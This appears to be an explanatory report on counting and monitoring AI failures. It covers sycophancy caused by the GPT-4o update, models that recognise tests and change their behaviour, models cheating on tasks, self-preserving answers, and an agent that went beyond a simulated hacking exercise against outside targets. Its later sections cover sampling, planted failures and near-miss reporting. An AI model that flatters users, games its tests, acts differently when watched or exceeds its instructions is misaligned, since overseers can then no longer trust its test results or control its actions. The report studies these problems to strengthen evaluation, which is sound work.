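The results give weaker support to the idea that a high reporting rate shows a hospital is safe. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in hospitals' rankings. Howell and colleagues expected hospitals with lower death rates to have a stronger safety culture and therefore report more, but found no significant association between reporting and either death rates or patients' ratings of their care. They concluded that reporting rates should not be used to assess a hospital's safety, which applies to rewarding a high rate as much as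 to punishing one.

Howell and colleagues cite an earlier review of patients' case notes, which found that the reporting system picked up only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. When so few errors are recorded, a small change in staff's willingness to report can affect the count more than a real difference in safety does.

The kinds of incidents staff report may be more informative than the number of reports. About 70% of the reports to the English system described incidents that caused no harm, and hospital pharmacies were especially likely to report them. Pharmacists routinely check prescriptions for errors, so they catch mistakes before they reach patients. Airline staff who log many chatbot errors before customers act on them may be doing the same. But if the same refund error appears in the log every month, the airline isn't learning from the reports, even though staff are reporting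 well.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update did well on the measures OpenAI had chosen, but it made ChatGPT worse by making it *sycophantic*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

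OpenAI trains its models partly through *reinforcement learning*. The model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer.

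A thumbs-down is reasonable to count because it usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. For example, someone who asks whether a reckless business plan is brilliant may well give a higher rating to an answer that says yes.

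Before OpenAI released the update, its *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the *A/B tests*, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems.

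OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's unease outweighed good numbers, and it decided to release the model. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

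OpenAI made two separate mistakes with the update. First, it trained the model to obtain users' approval. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Second, no test in the release process would have shown that the model had become more sycophantic. Lambert similarly blames both ordinary over-optimisation and training that had become more complicated faster than the tests had.

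The two mistakes need different solutions. Removing the thumbs signal would have reduced the pressure towards flattery, but OpenAI still could not have detected flattery from other sources. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was only that each change may have contributed. A sycophancy test could have caught the problem whatever its cause, but it would not have reduced the pressure towards flattery.

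Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks also made the A/B tests less useful. The tests looked at the same clicks, among other things, so they partly measured what the model had just been trained to get. We would expect a good result whether the model had become more helpful or more flattering. A company that judged the update by counting thumbs-down clicks could have recorded fewer failures while the model gave worse advice.

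OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and would block a release over poor behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be a better signal, but it still measures what users like, and someone could be satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with everything they say.

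### Can better measures prevent gaming?

*Unannounced measures* make gaming harder because people can't prepare for a check they don't expect. But a vendor can't work towards a standard it doesn't know about. A regulator could address this by publishing a list of 20 behaviours that matter and secretly choosing three at random to check each quarter. A vendor that neglected five of the 20 would have a 60% chance of facing a check on at least one of them in any quarter, and a 97% chance over a year. The regulator would have to do the checking itself, since keeping the choice secret achieves little if the vendor supplies the data.

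Several measures are harder to game than one, but they don't solve the problem. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model in which people neglect whatever goes unmeasured, so serious distortion occurs with either a few good measures or many poor ones. In 2011 the British government made England's four-hour target one of several indicators on a dashboard. This reduces the reward for gaming any single number, but it also reduces the pressure that seems to have shortened waits.

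The GPT-4o update shows that extra measures help only if someone acts when they conflict. Of OpenAI's many measures, only the testers' impressions pointed to the problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. It is more useful to investigate when measures conflict. Suppose the airline's incident log falls from 120 entries to 60, but random checks of 10,000 conversations before and after the fall each find about 100 errors. The airline should then suspect that its staff are logging less, because if errors had really halved, the second check would have found about 50.

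Separating the people who report from the people being judged reduces the motive for gaming the count. Campbell advised researchers to evaluate policies and refuse to evaluate individual administrators, partly because administrators who fear for their careers can sabotage the evaluation. The airline could likewise let its chatbot team use the incident log only to find and fix problems, and judge the team by a random sample of conversations that someone outside the team reads. The team would then have little to gain from keeping failures out of the log.

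This is probably the most useful of the three remedies, but its usefulness depends on how independent the outsiders are. In Texarkana, schools once paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved, and an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had taught the answers to questions on the final test. Bevan and Hood say that most of the bodies monitoring England's health targets had only limited independence. An auditor whom the airline hires and can replace has a similar reason to avoid finding too many errors.

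## Does a model that can tell when it is watched distort the count?

A model distorts a count of its failures if it can tell when it is watched and behaves differently as a result. Current models recognise tests much better than chance, and many mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested. The effect on their behaviour ranges from almost none to large, and it can make a model look worse as well as better. Counts from ordinary logs are less vulnerable than counts from tests, because the model sees little sign that a conversation is being recorded.

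### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

*Model situational awareness* is a model's ability to recognise its own circumstances, including whether anyone is testing or watching it. It differs from operator awareness, which belongs to the people running the system. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines a narrower term, *evaluation awareness*, as the capability to distinguish tests from deployment. Neither term implies that the model is conscious, and "believes" is shorthand here for whatever the model has inferred about its situation.

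A model's ability to tell tests from real use distorts a count only if the model behaves differently as a result. Such a change in behaviour is easy to confuse with recognising a test or mentioning it in its reasoning. A model that did both for every test would still have an accurate failure count if it gave real customers the same answers.

Suppose the airline's assistant invents a refund in 0.1% of conversations when it believes it is watched and in 0.5% otherwise. It recognises 80% of the airline's tests, but also suspects observation in 10% of conversations with real customers. The two failure rates are then:

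**tests: 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 0.18%**

**real use: 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.46%**

Over 10 million conversations, the tests would lead the airline to expect 18,000 invented refunds, but 46,000 would occur. The gap between the two rates is the product of two differences:

**gap = (share of tests recognised − share of real use suspected) × (failure rate unwatched − failure rate watched)**

The error in the test results here is 0.7 × 0.4%, or 0.28 percentage points. If either of the two differences being multiplied is zero, the test results are correct. The formula does not include how often the model mentions being tested.

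The gap can also create a false trend. If the next version of the assistant recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, the failure rate in tests falls by a third, from 0.18% to 0.12%, but customers still get invented refunds in 0.46% of conversations.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. But if the assistant recognised 80% of them as tests, only 600 show how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching, so the bound on its failure rate in that situation is 1 in 200. If it recognised all of them, the tests set no bound on that rate. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point formally, and adds that the model doesn't have to identify tests with certainty, because any reliable difference between tests and real use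 is enough, including a quirk in how testers write their prompts.

### How well can models recognise a test?

Li and colleagues collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether the user seemed to have a real problem or to be assessing the model. They scored the answers by the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. The scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

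A model's score differs from the share of tests it recognises. If the models' ratings of tests and of real use followed bell curves of equal width, a model that mistook 10% of real use for tests would recognise about 67% of tests with a score of 0.89 and about 39% with a score of 0.76. To recognise 80%, as in the airline example, it would need a score of about 0.93, higher than any of the 12 models achieved.

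Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The records may also have made the task easier, since the tests were mostly short questions and the real use leaned towards coding. A model could therefore get some answers right from the type of task alone. The models' judgments also depended on which model had written the answers in a record. In one experiment, all six models, including those that weren't Claude models, judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use.

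Other researchers look inside the model instead of asking it. They train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this with 200 test prompts and 200 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The best probe scored above 0.7 in every model the paper tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found a similar signal and concluded that models could probably identify existing deception tests as artificial. But a probe shows only that the model contains this information, and the model may not use it.

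### How often do models say so?

Developers mostly track what models write in their reasoning, since software can search it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that stated evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) for evidence that reasoning about graders and tests can emerge from training meant only to improve a model's abilities. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

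The figures depend heavily on the setting. The table below combines OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with a later OpenAI study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026):

| Setting | Model | Share of cases with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees' real coding tasks | Several | 0.76% |
| Simulations built from those tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
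| Simulations built from those tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research's tests, same reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research's tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Real coding sessions similar to a test about warnings | Six models | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| The test about warnings | The same six | 57.0% to 83.7% |

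Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra recognised the tests so often and partly because Apollo had only three days to run them. In 2025, Anthropic declined to publish full results from tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 involving blackmail and attempted murder, because the model showed many clear signs of recognising the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

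A low rate of stated awareness is less informative than a high one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar rates in its developer's safety tests and in deployment traffic, except in tests of attempts to break the model's safeguards. It warns that silence is not evidence that the model is unaware. Li and colleagues note that models which don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, though they may recognise them more often. Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, according to OpenAI, so its silence about being tested is probably less reassuring than theirs.

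### Does it change what they do?

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, used one task and calls the results very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the model may have responded to the hint rather than to being watched.

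Researchers can also strengthen or weaken the internal signal that separates tests from real use, a technique called *steering*. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did both to an open model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Weakening the signal left the rate of self-preserving answers almost unchanged, which suggests that awareness had not been making the model look safer. Strengthening it cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Weakening may have had little effect because the model had little awareness to remove, as it mentioned being tested in only 0.8% of its original answers.

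However, strengthening the signal raised those mentions only to 5.2%. If the model had changed its behaviour only in answers that mentioned a test, the rate of self-preserving answers could have fallen by about 5 points at most, but it fell by almost 17. Either the model often recognised the test without saying so, or steering changed its answers directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) explains that the second is a general problem, because the signal for "this is a test" can overlap with the signal for "refuse this request", so strengthening one may also strengthen the other. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar overlap, in which steering a model towards flattery raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did.

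Anthropic steered one of its own models in the same way. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that weakening the signal made the model cooperate modestly more with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be less careful with real users than in tests, which would make its test results too favourable. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real user who made the same request.

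Most reports find small effects. Anthropic's summary of Claude Sonnet 5's safety tests says that stated awareness of being tested was significantly higher than in earlier models but had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects". *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and a 2026 study in which stated awareness had limited effect. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about a test reduced models' covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them.

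Awareness of being tested can have a small average effect because it pushes behaviour in opposite directions. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sorted the reasoning of an open model, Qwen3-32B, by the purpose it gave for the test. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the user as testing its ability to follow instructions than when it described the user as testing its limits. The researchers then wrote the opening of the reasoning themselves in cases where the model had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 openings they tried shifted compliance in the predicted direction, which is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer.

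### When a test makes a model look worse

In an OpenAI study, all six models tested respected barriers, such as a denied request for access, less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The usual worry is the reverse, that models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. The test counted a failure if a model tried to get round the barrier. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

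The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain much of this. Infobae reports that they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. When they guessed instead that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, and presumably took the warning for one, they succeeded in only 22.8% of attempts. The real cases may also have been easier, since the researchers say they could match tests with real cases only approximately.

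This makes the second difference in the formula above negative. The model fails more often in situations it classifies as tests, so a test count overstates failures in real use. A developer that assumed tests always undercount failures, and raised its estimates accordingly, would have made this error larger.

A model that mistakenly believes it is in a simulation can also cause real failures. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and acted against simulated outside targets. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its behavior. If it attacked only because it had correctly identified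 the simulation, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of how it would act on real networks. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then exceeded their instructions.

### Tests built from real conversations

One remedy is to make the test almost identical to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes identifying details, and deletes the model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and OpenAI counts how many replacements show unwanted behaviour. This count serves as a forecast, which OpenAI can check after release by making the same count on real traffic.

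For GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's cases and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%, so awareness of testing could have exaggerated the improvement. But even if that awareness had prevented every serious failure in the cases where a model mentioned it, the rates in the remaining cases would be about 0.070% for Astra and 0.139% for Sol, still a fall of about half. When OpenAI compared only the tasks where neither model mentioned a test,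 the fall was about 57%.

Unspoken awareness is harder to rule out. It could explain the whole improvement only if Astra recognised more than half of the tasks and behaved perfectly in all of those, while Sol recognised none. OpenAI's realism check makes that seem unlikely. When shown pairs of real and simulated records, Sol chose the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, Astra may be better at this than Sol, and it needed only to notice something odd while it worked.

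When a coding agent runs a command in a simulation, another model has to invent the result, and Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistencies in those results can reveal the simulation. Newer models may also detect a simulation that earlier models did not. The older model's writing, which remains in the earlier part of the conversation, is another clue. Li and colleagues found that replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect of who wrote the rest. A developer that replays its own models' conversations should have less trouble with this than an outsider who mixes several companies' records.

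Even a perfect imitation covers only the situations in the old conversations. Suppose the airline's new assistant is friendlier, and customers respond by asking for exceptions to the refund rules. The old conversations contain few such requests, so replaying them would miss the failures those requests cause. OpenAI cautions that its employees' coding tasks also differ from customers' use, so its result is an additional signal about internal risk and not a direct measure of safety for customers.

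Outsiders can rarely run these tests, because developers can't usually share private conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the companies that built the models. Researchers can use the public conversations in WildChat instead, but these may not resemble the traffic of any one product. They can also build tests from known failures. OpenAI says that improving a model's results on such tests led to safer behaviour in production.

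### What deployment logs avoid

If the airline records every conversation and picks 10,000 at random afterwards, the assistant can't have behaved differently in those 10,000, because nothing distinguished them at the time. The failure rate in the sample should be about 0.46%, apart from chance variation and reviewers' mistakes. Any guess the assistant makes about being watched may change how often it fails, but the effect is the same in sampled and unsampled conversations.

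That protection disappears if the airline marks the conversations it intends to check. Suppose it selects 5% of customers, tells the assistant that staff may review their conversations, and then reviews only those. If the assistant always believes the notice, reviewers will see a failure rate of 0.1%, while the other customers still face a rate of 0.46%.

Some models behave differently when told they might be monitored. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues on ten models. Each model faced everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy, and was told either that it might be monitored or that it would not be. Averaged across 32 values, the rate of following the rule differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 percentage points,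 depending on the model. However, these prompts mentioned monitoring explicitly, and silent logging gives a model no such statement to react to. Most of the models were also small or old by 2026 standards.

Models sometimes suspect that real work is a test. The rate was 0.76% across OpenAI's internal coding tasks, but between 4.6% and 23.5% in the sessions that resembled the test about warnings. The figures come from different models and methods, which may explain part of the difference. Models may also become suspicious mainly when they meet an obstacle, which is when many failures occur. If so, an average rate over all traffic would understate the effect of suspicion on those failures.

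Telling a model that it is in deployment may not stop it from treating the situation as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to produce a marker whenever it recognised a test. Telling the model that the situation was not a test cut the marker's rate almost to zero, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. A company can test a model that is already serving customers, so being in deployment does not rule out being tested.

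A model that assumed it was always watched would fail in 0.1% of both the airline's tests and its real conversations. The airline would find no gap and could trust its count, but it would get the same result from a model that behaved well whether or not it was watched. The two models' failure rates would differ only if the first later concluded that nobody was checking, and its rate would then rise to 0.5%. Complete logs would record those failures, but the airline could not have predicted them from its earlier tests and logs.

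## What kinds of monitoring catch what counts miss?

Counts miss failures that monitors aren't built to detect, that nobody reports, or that take months to do harm. Reading a random sample of unflagged cases is the best way to estimate how many failures a monitor misses, but a precise estimate can take thousands of hours. Clustering conversations and collecting reports of near misses can reveal kinds of failure that nobody expected, but they don't show how common those failures are. A company also needs rules about who must act on the findings.

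### What practitioners say is missing

In March 2026 NIST published a survey of the field. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025 for government staff, AI companies, outside testers and academics. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks into six kinds of monitoring. The examples here are invented and concern a coding agent, which writes and runs software for a programmer:

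| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of edits that pass a project's tests |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Server errors and response times |
| Human factors | Quality of output and how people interact with it | Whether programmers read the code they accept |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Hidden instructions in a file the agent opens |
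| Compliance | Laws, standards and rules | Customers who break the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether junior programmers stop learning |

Workshop participants complained that they had no trusted guidelines and often did not know what to measure. The correct answers needed to check a system's output may arrive late or never, and logs may be scattered across many servers. One participant said that current efforts focus on incidents, which depend heavily on news coverage. Others mentioned Goodhart's law and the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Human factors made up a larger share of participants' remarks than of the literature, which could mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

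The survey records what practitioners find difficult but does not test which methods work. Following one product through the main methods helps show which ones do.

### Reading sessions the monitor did not flag

Suppose a company's coding agent handles 1 million sessions a week, and a monitor flags 10,000 of them. Staff read a random 1,000 of the flagged sessions and find 300 failures. They also read a random 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged sessions and find 2. Scaling up each sample gives:

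**flagged failures: 300 ÷ 1,000 × 10,000 = 3,000**

**unflagged failures: 2 ÷ 2,000 × 990,000 = 990**

The estimated total is 3,990 failures, or about 0.4% of sessions. Staff have to scale the two groups separately because they read a much larger share of the flagged sessions. They found 302 failures in the 3,000 sessions they read, which is about 10%, or 25 times the estimated rate for all sessions.

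The estimate for flagged sessions is fairly precise, with a 95% range of about 2,700 to 3,300. The other estimate rests on only two failures, so its range runs from roughly 120 to 3,570. The monitor could be catching anywhere from 46% to 96% of all failures. Extra reading should therefore go to unflagged sessions. If staff kept finding one failure per 1,000 and took ten minutes over each session, the range would narrow like this:

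| Unflagged sessions read | Failures found | 95% range for unflagged failures a week | Share of all failures the monitor catches | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 120 to 3,570 | 46% to 96% | 330 hours |
| 8,000 | 8 | 430 to 1,950 | 61% to 88% | 1,300 hours |
| 20,000 | 20 | 600 to 1,530 | 66% to 83% | 3,300 hours |
| 50,000 | 50 | 730 to 1,310 | 70% to 80% | 8,300 hours |

Whether the extra hours are worth it depends on the decision. Suppose the company will tolerate up to 2,000 missed failures a week, and above that will make the agent ask permission before every command, which programmers would hate. After staff read 2,000 sessions, the range extends from well below that limit to well above it, so they should read more. If they find 8 failures in 8,000 sessions, the upper end of the range is 1,950, and the company can leave the agent as it is. If they find 30, the range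 is 2,500 to 5,300, and the company should add the permission step. Either way, they wouldn't need to read 50,000. The company could spread the 1,300 hours over a month, provided it didn't change the agent or the monitor during that time.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) applied the same arithmetic to machine translations of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language. A panel of language models deliberately checked more of the riskier passages and found major errors in 6.9% of 3,000 items. Weighting each risk group by its share of the whole collection reduced the estimate to 2.9%, with a range of 2.3% to 3.5%. Of the 500 items ranked riskiest, 140 (28%) had major errors, compared with an estimated 1,363 in the whole collection. Checking only those 500 would have missed about nine in ten of the items with major errors. The range allows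 for chance but not for the panel's own mistakes.

Staff who save time by reading mainly the unflagged sessions that came closest to being flagged may miss many failures, because a failure that the monitor can't recognise may get a score of zero. Suppose 40,000 unflagged sessions had borderline scores, and staff find 20 failures in 1,000 of them, which implies 800 in all. If they then read 1,000 of the other 950,000 unflagged sessions and find no failures, those 950,000 could still contain up to 2,850 by the rule of three. Borderline sessions are still a good place to find examples for improving the monitor.

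Together, the groups also have to cover the whole collection. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which tests software for detecting grievances in text, draws one sample from sentences with high scores, one from sentences with very low scores and one from all sentences at random. Sentences with scores in between appear only in the random sample, so only that sample, or a properly weighted one, can support claims about the whole collection. When sampling sessions, a company could easily leave out those that crashed before the monitor read them.

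Reading random sessions is impractical for finding very rare failures. If the agent wipes a customer's disk once in a million sessions, staff who read 20,000 have a 2% chance of seeing it happen. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead samples from altered versions of a model that fail more often, then uses the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. Each estimate needs 1,024 labelled outputs. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures in most of the models studied. Some estimates were far too low or too high when the altered model failed in different ways from the original.

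### Planting known failures

A failure can go uncounted even after a monitor flags it, if a reviewer dismisses the flag or nobody files a report. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends introducing controlled faults into realistic work to test whether an organisation detects and contains them. If staff know how many faults they planted, the share that reaches the incident log is a direct estimate of the capture probability.

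Suppose the company copies 100 finished sessions, edits a failure into each copy and slips them into the monitor's queue. In one, the agent claims to have run tests that it skipped. The monitor flags 75, reviewers confirm 60 of those, and 45 reach the log. The capture probability is about 45%, with a range of 35% to 55%. If the log contains 90 real incidents of the same kinds, the agent probably had about 200 such failures, with a range of 160 to 260. The company also learns that 15 confirmed failures never reached the log, which is probably easier to fix than the failures missed by the monitor or the reviewers.

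Editing finished sessions also prevents the agent from recognising the test and behaving better, because it has already done its work. Reviewers might still recognise the test and read more carefully for a week, so the company should plant a few failures at a time without announcing them. It has to remove them from its counts afterwards, and it should never plant them in code that a customer will run.

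This method can mislead because people plant failures they can imagine, which may be easier to catch than real ones. If real failures are half as likely to reach the log as planted ones, the 90 incidents represent about 400 failures, not 200. Copying real failures from the log makes the test more realistic but doesn't remove the bias, because the company has already caught those failures.

### Finding problems nobody expected

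People who review sessions with a checklist tend to find what is on it. In *open-ended reading*, staff read random sessions without a checklist and write down anything that seems wrong. A problem that affects 1% of sessions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300. Reading that many takes about 50 hours and should reveal most of the common problems that nobody expected, if the readers notice them. Finding rarer problems requires software.

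*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this kind of monitoring. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and another model writes a title and description for each cluster. The tool discards clusters that come from too few people, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts can then browse thousands of clusters without reading any conversations.

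In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a week of the coding agent's sessions would cost about $490, or more if the sessions are much longer than chats. Anthropic also used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write search-engine spam. Coordinated misuse like this may be impossible to see in any single conversation.

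In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers design their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. A count of failures doesn't show this, because it omits the stakes of sessions that went well. The Oxford team found that people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. A company that counted pushback as failure could therefore lower its count by making Claude more agreeable.

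The tool works much less well for measuring how often Claude misbehaves. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. Claude also tends to assume the worst in its descriptions, so it may describe an answer that agrees with the user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. The published accuracy figures apply to conversation topics, not to judgments about Claude's behaviour.

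Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Rare failures may not appear at all. If the tool discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, a failure has to affect at least one conversation in 5,000 to show up in a sample of 250,000. Clustering is therefore good for finding fairly common problems, but a company needs another method to count them.

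### Near misses and users' reports

Suppose the coding agent tries to delete a customer's live database and the programmer refuses permission. Most incident logs would have nothing to record, even though the next programmer may be tired and approve the same request.

Older industries often require reports of near misses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives an example from American nuclear power. A plant must report an event that could have disabled the backup system for removing leftover heat, even if the system kept working and the plant never needed it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges official AI reporting schemes partly on whether they explicitly cover near misses.

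People are more likely to report a near miss if the report can't hurt them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports. NASA runs it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so people in aviation can report a mistake without sending it straight to their regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal to improve the EU's AI incident rules in a similar way, by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators.

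A company can do much of this without waiting for a law. It could give staff a short form, send the forms to a team that doesn't manage the people who fill them in, and promise not to use them in performance reviews. It might also log every command that a programmer refuses. Nobody has to spend time reporting refusals, but many will have harmless explanations, such as a programmer changing her mind, so somebody has to read a sample.

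Users also provide early warnings. They noticed both declines in Claude's quality before Anthropic found the causes. Their reports are much more useful if staff can find the session they concern, and Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI lets users include a conversation's identifier for this reason. Asking everyone for feedback works less well. A participant in the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and unhappy people to answer them.

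As in English hospitals, the number of reports is a poor measure of danger, but a single report can be valuable if it describes something new. The company should therefore have staff closely read the first few reports of any new kind instead of waiting for the total to rise.

### Investigating a single failure

One well-documented accident can be more useful to engineers than hundreds of database entries. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites a study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The study identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, largely because regulators had published detailed investigations. News reports seldom contain that much detail. The AI Incident Database has tried to add the missing detail by recording responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one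 by March 2025.

Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three kinds of cause in incidents involving AI agents. Suppose the coding agent deletes a folder that a customer needed. A *system factor* comes from how the company built the agent, such as an update that let it run commands without asking. A *contextual factor* comes from the situation, such as an outdated instruction file that described the folder as temporary. A *cognitive error* is a visible mistake in how the agent handled the task, such as ignoring a warning that the folder was in use. The term "cognitive error" describes behaviour and doesn't assume that the agent thinks like a person.

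Each cause suggests a different repair, and investigators need different records to tell them apart:

| Records | Contents | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, outside material, written reasoning and actions, with times | What the agent read before it acted |
| System records | Exact version, settings and a log of changes | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
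| Tool records | Attempted actions, permissions, errors, and the state before and after | Whether a tool failed or let the agent do too much |

An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it doesn't always match what produced an action, so investigators may also have to recreate the failure. They need access to the same version of the agent in the same environment, and it may take many runs because an agent can respond differently to identical instructions. If the failure occurs in one run out of 20, investigators need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

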